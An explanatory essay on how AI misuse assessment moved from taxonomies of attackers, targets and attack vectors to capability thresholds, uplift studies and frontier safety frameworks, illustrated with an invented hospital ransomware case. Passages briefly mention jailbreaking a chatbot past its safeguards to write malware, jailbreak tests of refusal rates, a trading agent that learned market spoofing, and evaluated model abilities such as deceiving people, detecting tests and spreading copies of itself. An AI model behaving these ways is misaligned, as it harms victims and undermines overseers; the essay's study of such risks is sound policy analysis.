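# How the assessment of AI misuse moved from attackers and attack methods to model capabilities and uplift

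## Two ways to describe the same misuse of AI

Some people use artificial intelligence (AI) to defraud others, break into computers, spread propaganda or get help building a weapon. Researchers call such deliberate harm misuse, or malicious use, and describe it in two main ways. The actor-and-vector framing describes who attacks, what they attack and how. The threshold-and-uplift framing describes the risk by what an AI model can do and how much it adds to what people could do without it. Most studies used the actor-and-vector framing before the spread of large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. Since 2023 the companies that build the strongest models have worked mainly with thresholds and uplift. Both framings can describe the same event, as an invented case shows.

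Four people want to extort money from a regional hospital. One of them used to work in IT support, and none has ever broken into a large network. They buy an ordinary subscription to a language model and work with it for three weeks. It helps them write emails that look like notices from the hospital's payroll office, understand a published flaw in the hospital's remote-access software, and write code that exploits it. Once inside the network, they install ransomware, which locks the hospital out of its patient records until it pays.

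The elements of the case are real. According to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), AI companies have seen criminal and state-linked groups use models to analyse disclosed vulnerabilities and generate code for hacking tools. Defenders now sometimes have only days to fix a flaw after it is disclosed.

### The attacker, the target and the method

A police analyst might record the attack as follows. Four criminals of modest skill, working for money, attacked a regional hospital. They chose a hospital because it cannot go long without its records. They got in through a deceptive email and an unpatched server. They succeeded because the server required only a password and the hospital kept its backups on the same network.

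In this description the group is the threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that might cause harm on purpose. Analysts usually grade threat actors by skill and resources, and these four would rank far below a state intelligence service. A threat actor may not have attacked yet, so the term is broader than "attacker", which the US cybersecurity agency CISA defines in its glossary *Explore Terms* as an individual, group, organisation or government that executes an attack. The hospital is the target, meaning the person, organisation or system that the actor sets out to harm. The email and the server are attack vectors, the methods or routes by which an attack reaches its target.

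Analysts also sort attacks into security domains, which are broad areas of harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known division, into digital, physical and political security. The hospital case belongs to digital security, even though a patient whose ambulance is diverted to the next town may be physically harmed.

Motive matters a good deal here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. Its glossary also defines penetration testing, in which authorised experts simulate an attack on a network so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. If the hospital had hired the four people, much of their work before the encryption could have looked the same.

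The hospital can also use the record to study its defence. An attack usually takes several steps, and defenders have a chance to notice it at each one, even though they have to find and patch every critical flaw and attackers may need only one. A step-by-step account of the three weeks would show the hospital where its staff could have caught the intruders.

### The model, its uplift and the threshold

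Staff at the company that built the model would start instead with what the model can do. It can turn a published description of a software flaw into working attack code, and it can guide a person without specialist training through the steps that follow. Suppose groups of this skill would get into a hospital of this kind in 5 of every 100 attempts using a search engine and the hacking tools already on sale, and in 20 of every 100 if they also had the model. The company has to decide whether a model with that effect exceeds a threshold it set in advance.

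The gap of 15 percentage points is the uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task over a stated baseline. The baseline is the set of tools the analyst assumes the person has without the model, here the search engine and the existing hacking tools. The uplift for the same attack changes with the baseline. If the baseline included last year's models, and these had already brought such groups to 18 successes in 100, the new model would add only 2 points.

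Real figures of this kind come from uplift studies, which Bengio and colleagues define as systematic comparisons of how people perform a task with access to a model and with a relevant baseline, such as the internet without AI. Companies do not always specify how large a difference should cause concern. Amazon sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "material uplift" and cites controlled trials as the way to measure it, but gives no figure for what counts as material. This is one reason Amazon scored only 25% for quantitative thresholds in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

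Companies make these assessments for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Developers set out their thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These policies typically have an if-then form, in which the developer will take certain measures if a model reaches a certain level.

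To set a threshold, a developer needs a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given actor could cause a given harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. The term has a somewhat different sense in computer security. The glossary entry *threat modeling* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defence sides of a thing such as a host, an application or a system. A hospital that follows NIST would begin with the network it has to protect, whereas an AI developer begins with the model and works outwards to the people who might use it, without being able to know most of their eventual targets.

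Safeguards are measures that make it harder to misuse a model or steal its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has accounted for the safeguards. Suppose the model refuses most of the four criminals' requests and the company closes two of their accounts, reducing the chance of success for groups like theirs from 20 in 100 to 8 in 100. The model still adds 3 percentage points over the baseline. The residual risk from those 3 points depends on how many groups would try and how much damage each would do, since risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

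### Which facts serve which decision

| Fact about the hospital case | Actor-and-vector description | Threshold-and-uplift description |
|---|---|---|
| Who the four are and why they chose a hospital | Central | Absent, apart from their level of skill |
| The route through email and server | Central | A sample of tasks the model can help with |
| The weak login and the badly placed backups | Faults for the hospital to repair | Hidden inside the success rates |
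| The chance of success without the model | Absent | 5 in 100 |
| The chance of success with the model | Absent | 20 in 100 |
| How far safeguards on the model would lower that chance | Absent | Needed to judge residual risk |

The figures of 5 and 20 in the third row apply only to a group of this skill attacking a hospital with these defences, so they don't measure the model alone. A second login check on the server might bring both figures close to zero. An analyst who reports only the 15-point difference therefore leaves assumptions about the attacker and the target unstated. The police record lists the model among the criminals' tools but doesn't show whether they would have succeeded without it.

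The gap hardly matters to police detectives, who need names, payment trails and links to other attacks. A percentage will not help them find anyone. The hospital's managers need to know which server to patch and where to put the backups. The model's abilities might interest them, since faster attackers leave less time for repairs, but almost all their tasks come from the actor-and-vector description.

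The developer, by contrast, decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. It does not know who will commit crimes with the model, and it has no access to hospital servers. At Google DeepMind, staff assess a new frontier model against the company's thresholds before its first external release, with some exceptions for small, low-risk trials. If the model reaches no threshold, the company treats the risk as acceptable. If it reaches a misuse threshold, release depends on the residual risk, which staff may judge by the strength of the safeguards, the scale of the release, the record of past misuse and the abilities of models already on the market. Considering those other models is a way to judge marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. The comparison here is with rival AI models rather than older tools.

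OpenAI made a decision of this sort in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two levels and one that none of its earlier models had reached. The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led tests, and did not involve any criminal group or victim. In one test, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and chained them into a working attack that ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In tests that used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) to ask for forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, planned to limit the most advanced cyber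 functions to a small group of testers at first, and released the model on 3 September.

A hospital could learn little from that assessment about whether it is in danger. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and one ransomed hospital falls far short of that. OpenAI notes that its other protections deal with many smaller harms. The police and the hospital are concerned with the single attack, but within the framework the four criminals matter mostly as a sign of what a great many such groups could do if a model removed the bottlenecks that now limit them.

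### A change of emphasis

Researchers produced most of the taxonomies of attackers, targets and methods between about 2016 and 2021. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have since adopted similar ones in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Google DeepMind was the third company to adopt one, in May 2024, the same month sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Legislators then built on the companies' work. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and by 2026 New York's RAISE Act and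 the European Union's AI Act were also partly based on the same approach.

The two framings overlap. Brundage and colleagues already gave a section of their report to what AI systems could do, and one of their scenarios was automation that gives low-skill individuals attack capabilities once limited to the highly skilled, which comes close to what developers now call uplift. Attackers also still appear in the newer documents. Google DeepMind defines misuse risk as the risk that threat actors will use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, and ties its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "low to medium resourced actors". OpenAI's list of what Astra's safeguards had to prevent began with malicious actors using the model.

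The frameworks also differ on whether they cover attacks like the one on the hospital. Anthropic had earlier listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, without a formal threshold. It removed the references to cyber operations from the version of its policy released on 24 February 2026 and gave no explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The four criminals' 15 points of uplift would therefore be relevant to OpenAI's cyber threshold, but that version of Anthropic's policy has no such threshold.

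## How the older taxonomies sorted misuse by attacker, target and method

The division of misuse into digital, physical and political security came out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. Brundage and colleagues brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and published their report a year later after further research. The 26 authors worked at universities, think tanks, a security company, OpenAI and elsewhere. The older and newer framings have some people in common, including Dario Amodei, an author of the report who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic.

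The group defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. They considered technology that existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They left out accidents and other unintended harms, such as mass unemployment or those from a careless race between rival developers, so every case they discuss has an attacker.

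### From the properties of AI to changes in threats

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes six properties of AI that matter for security before it lists any attacks. AI is dual-use, so it can serve harmful ends as readily as helpful ones. For example, a program that finds flaws in code is useful to both attackers and defenders. AI systems are often efficient and scalable. Once trained, they can do a task more cheaply than a person, and they can do more of it with more computing power or more copies. They can outperform people at some tasks. They let people act anonymously and at a psychological distance from their victims. New techniques spread quickly, since other researchers often reproduce an algorithm within weeks. Finally, AI systems have weaknesses, such as misreading an image after someone has altered a few pixels.

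Brundage and colleagues used these properties to predict three changes if defences did not keep up. The first was that existing threats would expand. Their main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker researches one victim and writes a message to fit. It works better than mass email but takes skilled labour, so attackers have to choose between quality and quantity. If software does the research and writing, more people can carry out the attack, repeat it more often, and target victims who were previously not worth the effort. They also no longer need to speak the victim's language. Anonymity and distance might also make some people more willing to attack.

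New threats would also appear. Some would involve tasks beyond any human team, such as choosing the flight path of every drone in a swarm. Others would exploit the AI systems that defenders had started to rely on, for instance by altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Third, the authors expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

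This is a fairly good argument from principles. If a task becomes cheap and easy to copy, we should expect more people to do it. But the paper gives no estimate of how many more attackers there would be, or how soon.

### One story for each domain

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrates its security domains with short pieces of fiction. In the one for digital security, a woman named Jackie manages a supposedly hack-proof security robot. An AI system works out from her online profile that she would probably open a brochure about model trains. The brochure carries malware, which steals her password when she next logs in to the robot's controls.

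The physical security story is written as an incident report. A cleaning robot of the same make as a ministry's own robots enters with them through the underground car park and cleans corridors until it recognises the finance minister. It then drives up to her and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop in Potsdam but can trace it no further because the buyer paid in cash.

In the political story, a man called Avinash writes angry posts about corruption and orders materials for a protest. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. The attacker is the state, and the victim is one of its citizens. The frameworks that AI developers wrote later barely cover this kind of surveillance.

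For each domain, the authors also listed points at which somebody could intervene. The measures for drones didn't depend on knowing how good the AI was. DJI then held about 70% of the consumer drone market, so a government could reach most drones by setting standards for a handful of manufacturers. Shops could restrict sales, software could keep drones away from airports, and existing controls on explosives would still limit what a drone could carry.

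"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made more general recommendations. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. It also recommended that the field borrow practices from computer security and bring more kinds of people into the discussion. It proposed four areas for research: lessons from cybersecurity, limits on openness in publishing, a culture of responsibility, and technical and legal defences. The proposals on openness included "central access", in which customers use an AI service without getting the technology behind it. Companies now sell many of their strongest models in much this way.

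The report relied on expert judgement, supported by published demonstrations. In one of these, the security firm ZeroFox built a system that wrote tailored tweets and got a high share of recipients to click on a link. The report offered a catalogue of scenarios and a research agenda, which could help a funder choose what to study or a laboratory consider whether to publish a result. It did not rank the threats or give them probabilities, so readers could not use it to decide which threat to tackle first. The authors also discussed how attack and defence might balance out over the following years, and said that they still disagreed among themselves.

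### Ranking eighteen crimes

Researchers at the Dawes Centre for Future Crime, part of University College London, set out to rank crimes involving AI. They first collected examples from academic papers, the news and fiction, which they treated as a gauge of public anxieties. In February 2019 they invited 31 people to a two-day workshop. Fourteen came from universities, ten from the public sector, including the police and defence, and seven from private companies. The participants looked up to 15 years ahead and could count something as a crime even if no law yet forbade it.

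The participants worked in groups of four to six and rated each crime on four dimensions. Harm covered damage to victims and society. Criminal profit was how far the crime would achieve the criminal's aim, which could be making money, spreading terror or ruining someone's reputation. Achievability was how feasible the crime would be. A high score for defeatability, despite the name, meant that the crime was hard to stop. Groups had to rate each dimension separately, so they judged harm on the assumption that the crime had succeeded.

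Each group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and placed them on a grid of 16 squares, with one grid per dimension. The grid had seven columns, tall in the middle and one square high at each end, so only one crime could be the most harmful and only one the least. The researchers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same, averaged across the groups and put all four dimensions on a common scale. They then gave each crime a combined score:

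threat = the smaller of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how bad it would be. The threat score is the smaller of the two, so a crime cannot rank high on one alone. Suppose a crime scores −1.2 for achievability and 0.4 for difficulty of defeat, but 1.5 for harm and 1.0 for profit. The sums are −0.8 and 2.5, so its threat score is −0.8, and it ranks low despite the damage it could do.

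The result was a list of 18 crimes. Audio and video impersonation came top, and five others joined it in the highest group.

| Crime | Harm | Criminal profit | Achievability | Difficulty of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | High, but the lowest of its four ratings | High | High |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Tailored phishing | Slightly above average | High | High | High |
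| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | High | Lower | High |
| Large-scale blackmail | Average | High | Fairly low | High |
| AI-written fake news | Above average | Below average | Above average | Above average |

Participants worried that software might not be able to detect impersonation in the long run, leaving changes in people's behaviour as the only defence. But if everyone learned to distrust video, genuine video evidence would also become less convincing. Forgery, meaning the sale of fake art or music, was at the bottom of the list. The art trade has dealt with forgers for centuries, and an image in the style of a great painter is still far from a canvas that would fool an auction house.

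The low group also included AI-assisted stalking, which participants rated low for harm because it targets one person at a time. Someone who runs a domestic abuse unit would probably have rated it higher. The rating reflects a decision to measure harm across society, and anyone who uses the ranking also adopts that decision.

The exercise could help a police force or a ministry decide where to spend money. The researchers suggested looking for crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat. Attacks with driverless vehicles seem to fit, since barriers that stop ordinary cars should also stop driverless ones. The researchers claimed little precision for their results because the crimes differed a lot in scale, "profit" means something different for a terrorist than for an embezzler, and they had no firm basis for how they weighted the four dimensions.

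### Who would be guilty

In *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) repeatedly considered whether a court could convict anyone of a crime involving AI, which police don't need to know to plan for one. They worked from published research, without a workshop. In October 2017 they searched five academic databases for work on AI and crime, but most of what they found concerned the use of AI to prevent crime. They then searched for each type of offence in turn, using the headings of *Archbold*, the standard reference book for criminal lawyers in England. They found nothing significant for nine types, including money laundering and firearms offences. They found relevant work on the other five: financial crime, drugs, offences against the person, sexual offences, and theft and fraud together with forgery.

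King and colleagues kept a case only if it was plausible with existing technology, was a crime in domestic law, and needed AI as an "essential" factor, meaning that the crime would probably not have happened without AI. This last test is close to the comparison with a baseline that developers now make when they measure uplift. But King and colleagues applied it by reading papers, used it only as a yes-or-no filter, and did not estimate how much more likely AI made each crime.

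They traced four recurring problems across the five types of offence. AI systems may behave in ways that nobody planned, which they called emergence. It may be unclear who is liable. Investigators may struggle to monitor systems that act quickly or across several platforms. And AI may influence people psychologically, for example by winning their trust.

One experiment shows how the first two problems combine. In a simulated market, a trading program learned by trial and error to make money by placing orders that misled other traders and that it would never complete. In a real market this is a crime called spoofing. Criminal law usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind, but here the program performed the act and no person intended it. Brundage and colleagues would have excluded this case because their definition requires someone who means harm.

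King and colleagues compared four ways in which a court might assign blame. It could hold the AI system itself liable, but the system has no legal personality and, in their view, no intentions. It could treat the system as an instrument and convict the person who used it to commit the crime. It could borrow the military rule under which a commander answers for crimes he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. Or it could convict a developer or user who did not intend the harm but was reckless or negligent about a natural and probable result. In the hospital case, the instrument approach is enough to convict the four criminals, who clearly meant to do what they did. Only the negligence approach would extend liability to the company that built the model.

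Liability also affects which crimes become attractive. Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, won more than 500 cases between 2000 and 2016 against smugglers who used crewed submarines, with an average sentence of ten years. An uncrewed submarine has nobody on board to arrest, and if its owners can wipe the software, investigators may be unable to trace it to them.

The review maps offences against problems and discusses possible remedies. A legislator could use the map to find gaps in the law, and a research funder to find gaps in knowledge. Homicide and terrorism were largely missing from the literature, but the authors thought both deserved attention, so it would be a mistake to take an empty space on the map as reassurance.

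### Crimes with AI and attacks on AI

In November 2020 the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol published the most practical of these works, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. It drew on the three organisations' own research, posts in criminal forums and a March 2020 workshop attended by members of an international cybercrime task force. The report separated malicious uses, in which criminals employ AI to further an attack, for example by writing better malware, from malicious abuses, in which they attack or get around an AI system that somebody else runs. Playing a hidden command to a smart speaker so that it unlocks a door is an example of abuse.

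They also separated present misuses, which had documented cases or research behind them, from future ones. One present example was a program, rented out on Russian forums for about $54 a week, that solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. They also described PassGAN, an experimental password guesser that matched 51% to 73% more passwords than a conventional tool did alone. This comparison with an older tool is effectively a measure of marginal risk, though it measures the software's performance rather than a person's chance of breaking into anything.

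Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol also looked for AI in real malware. They wrote rules to detect three popular machine-learning toolkits and ran them on VirusTotal, an online service that scans suspicious files, but got only false alarms. A search of Trend Micro's records for malware that connected to commercial AI services found nothing either. They cautioned that these results could not prove that no such malware existed.

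The half of the report on future threats consists of scenarios, some of them inventive. An artist had used salt to draw a ring of road markings that a self-driving car could lawfully enter but not leave, and one scenario has criminals trapping cars in the same way to block a street during a robbery. For present threats, the report often adds countermeasures. According to the summary by Riehle (2021) in *Report on Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, the organisations recommended that police also use AI against crime and that more research be done on defensive technology. A security team could use the report to decide which attacks to prepare for now and which to monitor.

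### Where the categories give way

The categories in all these works overlap, and some of the authors said so. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that hackers can cause physical damage and that a physical attack can have a political purpose. In the Dawes Centre's list, fake video belongs to impersonation but could also supply the evidence for blackmail. Use and abuse overlap too. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol put malware that draws on commercial AI services under a heading about abusing those services, although by their own definition it would be a use. Someone who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards and then has it write malware is both abusing and using it.

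Overlap between categories hardly matters for many purposes. A detective, for example, can file a case under two headings. It matters more when somebody wants to count attacks or divide a budget, because the same crime may appear twice and the totals will depend on how finely a taxonomy divides its categories.

A more serious weakness is that these lists give no way to tell when a possible threat has become real. In early 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, though 62% of respondents in a survey at a major security conference expected one within a year. Such attacks have happened since, so that part of the catalogue has held up well. But a reader in 2018 could not have learned from it what to watch for or how to respond when the attacks came.

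The Dawes Centre's ranking has the same gap because participants compare the crimes only with one another. One of the 18 would land in the column for the worst even if all were harmless, and the ranking would stay the same if all became twice as dangerous. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol came closest to a test, because they searched for evidence and reported what they found. But they counted laboratory demonstrations as present-day misuse, and did not say what anyone should do differently if the next search found AI in a piece of malware.

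General-purpose models are also hard to place in these lists, because most entries pair one method with one kind of AI system, such as a voice cloner for impersonation or a navigation system for drones. During the Dawes Centre's workshop, news broke of an AI text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release. The researchers cited this as evidence that AI-written fake news was achievable. The program would also have helped with phishing messages, blackmail letters and false product reviews, all of which had separate entries.

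The problem is even clearer in how Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol treated GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in June 2020. They placed it under "content generation", in the half of their report about the future. There they described phishing emails in less common languages, disinformation, text for fake websites, messages in the style of a company's chief executive, and working computer code for people who cannot program. They recognised how much the model could do, but their scheme had no place for a single model that enabled so many kinds of misuse. A company about to release such a model would have to reassess nearly every entry on the list, and would still have no rule for deciding whether to release it.

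The catalogue of methods fits a language model badly. The six properties that Brundage and colleagues started from, and on which the catalogue was built, fit better, since efficiency and scale apply to the model whatever a criminal does with it.

### Readers who still need a list

This work was written for policymakers and people interested in policing, rather than for a company with a model to release. University College London's press release *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) gave the aim as letting policymakers and others act before new "crime harvests" arrived. The Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* (2020) presented the findings to people interested in policing, and the researchers wrote a policy briefing to accompany them. UNICRI (2020) described its joint report as information for law enforcers, policymakers and other organisations.

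These readers have good reasons to sort by attacker, target and method. As with the hospital attack, police can investigate a phone call made with a cloned voice without knowing what the model behind it can do. Parliaments define offences by what people do and intend. Defences also tend to follow the method. A bank that stops accepting a voice as proof of identity has protected itself against every voice cloner, including future ones. Criminologists still think in similar terms. *The New Actor Artificial Intelligence in Criminology and Criminal Justice* starts from the perpetrator, the victim and the justice system, and adds AI as a fourth actor.

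Organisations that run AI systems use such lists as well. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, open their discussion of cyber threats with "A Taxonomy in Four Cuts". They also set students an exercise in applying STRIDE to a health service that includes an AI agent. STRIDE is a checklist that sorts threats into six types, such as impersonating a user, tampering with data or blocking a service.

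This reply answers most of the complaint about general-purpose models, which mainly concerns developers. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the missing trigger. A police chief also has to decide when to move officers from burglary to voice fraud, and a ranking from a single workshop in 2019 doesn't show when to do that. Security teams also seem to want more than a taxonomy, since the chapter by Darapaneni and colleagues follows its taxonomy with a section called "What Large Models Change for the Attacker".

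## Why assessment moved to the model, and which kinds of misuse were left out

A company could not use the older taxonomies to decide whether to release a new language model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that developers test each model for dangerous abilities and base the decision on the results. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. One of them, Shahar Avin, had been a lead author of the 2018 report on malicious use. The paper did not dispute the older work, and it cited that report for the ways people might misuse a model.

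### The case for testing the model

One general-purpose model can be used in many attacks. Developers train these models to be good at a wide range of tasks, and the models may also gain abilities that nobody planned, including dangerous ones. Regulators at the time mostly sorted AI by its use. The draft of the European Union's AI Act, for example, listed "high-risk" applications. Shevlane and colleagues still wanted regulators to assess the area of use, but they pointed out that a model with dangerous abilities could be a threat even in a product that looks harmless. A model sold for summarising laboratory reports might also be able to help someone make a toxin, and a test of the model's chemistry abilities would be relevant to every product built on it.

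The developer also controls the model, but not the attacker. It can delay a training run, change the training data, limit access or withdraw the model. Shevlane and colleagues thought nobody could replace the developer's own testers, who know how the model works and have deeper access to it than outsiders. These are good reasons for developers to test their models, but they do not show that the model is the best place to stop misuse, because measures outside the developer's control could work better.

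Testers can also act before any harm occurs. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers study smaller models before a large training run, test the large model at intervals during training and again before release, and continue afterwards because users find new ways to use it. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, by contrast, could only search for AI in malware already in circulation. For a harm such as an engineered epidemic, there may be no earlier cases to study, and the first could be too damaging to wait for.

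The authors offered a simple rule for these tests. A developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. They listed nine abilities to look for:

- attacking computer systems
- deceiving people
- persuading and manipulating them
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
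- planning over long periods
- building AI systems
- awareness of its own situation, such as whether it is undergoing a test
- spreading copies of itself

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" counted a harm as extreme if it killed tens of thousands of people, caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disrupted the social and political order on a similar scale. Its examples of disruption included war between states and "a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse".

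Such tests can miss capabilities. Researchers had used GPT-3 for many months before they found that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Researchers can also learn little from a test about how well society would cope with an attack. Shevlane and colleagues left out what they called structural risks, which depend heavily on social, political and economic forces, because model testing is less informative about them. They called model evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that developers might trust it too much. So before any company published a framework, the choice to test models had begun to limit which risks were assessed.

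### Where else someone could stop misuse

Restricting a model is only one way to prevent harm. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a series of stages called the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the necessary capabilities, from AI and from elsewhere, and carries out the misuse. The misuse then causes harm, and other people respond. With fake political images, for example, the developer could block certain requests, a social network could label the images or show them to fewer people, and a court could punish whoever made them.

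Some of their examples needed no change to a model. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write 1,001 comments and submitted them to a consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Officials took the comments seriously until the student said a model had written them. Partly in response, the US government added CAPTCHAs to its portal for comments on federal rules.

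Restrictions also have a cost, because almost anything that hinders misuse hinders legitimate use too. Anderljung and Hazell called this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and proposed a way to estimate it. In simplified notation, it is the product of four ratios:

tradeoff = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

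A result above 1 means the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Suppose a model has one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and the average misuse does 50 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. A filter that blocks 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses scores 0.001 × 50 × 40 × 1 = 2, so it is worth having. A filter that can hardly distinguish phishing emails from marketing emails, and blocks 50% of misuses and 20% of legitimate uses, scores only 0.125. Developers would struggle to estimate most of these terms, especially the number of misuses, so the formula probably works better as a checklist than as a calculation.

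Anderljung and Hazell thought that restrictions on capabilities were often blunt. A developer who sees the question "what are the most effective ways to hack this network?" doesn't know whether it comes from a criminal or from someone hired to protect the network. People who intervene later can see what the user did with the answer. Anderljung and Hazell therefore favoured restricting capabilities mainly where later measures are not enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can target misuse with little effect on other users. Their example is nuclear weapons, which are so difficult to defend against that governments try to limit who can get them.

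Anderljung and Hazell reached different conclusions in their three case studies. One concerned MegaSyn, a program for discovering drugs. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in it so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Running on a 2015 laptop, it listed more than 40,000 within hours, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggested offering such programs only through an online service that blocks the most toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results. Even in this case, they thought controls on chemical suppliers probably mattered more.

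For harmful images and spear phishing, they were less confident that blocking would work. A filter might miss a request for a violent image worded as "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid" and block a swimmer's question about breaststroke. They preferred measures that would help others after the content was generated, such as hidden marks that let a social network recognise an AI-generated image. Their argument therefore supports strict limits on a few capabilities and a mix of other measures for the rest. The frameworks that companies wrote afterwards roughly follow this pattern.

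### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies still had to decide which capabilities belonged in the small group. In April 2025 OpenAI published five criteria for this, drawing partly on Meta's framework. It tracks a capability most closely only if the risk meets all of them:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
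- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area reaches OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that threat actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

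These criteria exclude some of the kinds of misuse listed in the older catalogues. OpenAI has announced its decisions on cyberattacks, biological weapons and political manipulation. Its framework includes no decision on drone attacks, fraud or sexual deepfakes, so the table's entries for those are inferred from the wording. The entry for political manipulation in the last column is also inferred, because OpenAI said that political manipulation did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones it failed.

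| Kind of misuse | Result | Whose verdict | Criteria that seem to decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | OpenAI's | Meets all five |
| Biological weapons | Tracked | OpenAI's | Meets all five |
| Political manipulation | Not tracked | OpenAI's | Severe; instantaneous or irremediable |
| Drone attacks | Probably fails | Inferred | Net new |
| Fraud | Probably fails | Inferred | Instantaneous or irremediable |
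| Sexual deepfakes | Probably fails | Inferred | Severe |

Drone attacks were a large part of the physical domain in the 2018 report. An attacker can already fly explosives into a crowd without help from a frontier model, so most such attacks would not be net new. An attack by a large autonomous swarm might be net new, and might kill enough people to count as severe. But testing a language model would reveal little about whether anyone could get the drones and explosives.

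Fraud is the hardest kind of misuse to classify. No single fraud comes near OpenAI's threshold for harm, but a very large number might if the company counted them together. Personalised fraud in any language at almost no cost could also count as net new, since OpenAI includes scale and cost in that criterion. However, harm on that scale would build up over months, giving banks time to block payments and change their checks. Anderljung and Hazell point out that financial institutions also have a reason to invest in security, because US law lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50.

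Sexual deepfakes do meet the last criterion, because the victim feels the harm at once and nobody can recall every copy. They still don't qualify, because OpenAI's definition counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses and does not mention humiliation or fear. Anderljung and Hazell reached the opposite verdict on DeepNude, an app that altered photographs to make clothed people look naked. They found that the app did more harm than good and concluded that it would be better if some capabilities did not exist. A developer that weighed harm against benefit in this way would restrict such an app however few people it hurt.

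An area also meets the severity criterion if its worst plausible case is severe enough. The ransomed hospital would fall far short by itself, but cybersecurity qualifies because a much stronger attack could disable industrial or military systems. Fraud and stalking have no equally obvious worst case that would qualify them. Of the six crimes that the Dawes Centre's workshop placed in its highest group, only tailored phishing and attacks on AI-controlled systems clearly fit a category that OpenAI tracks.

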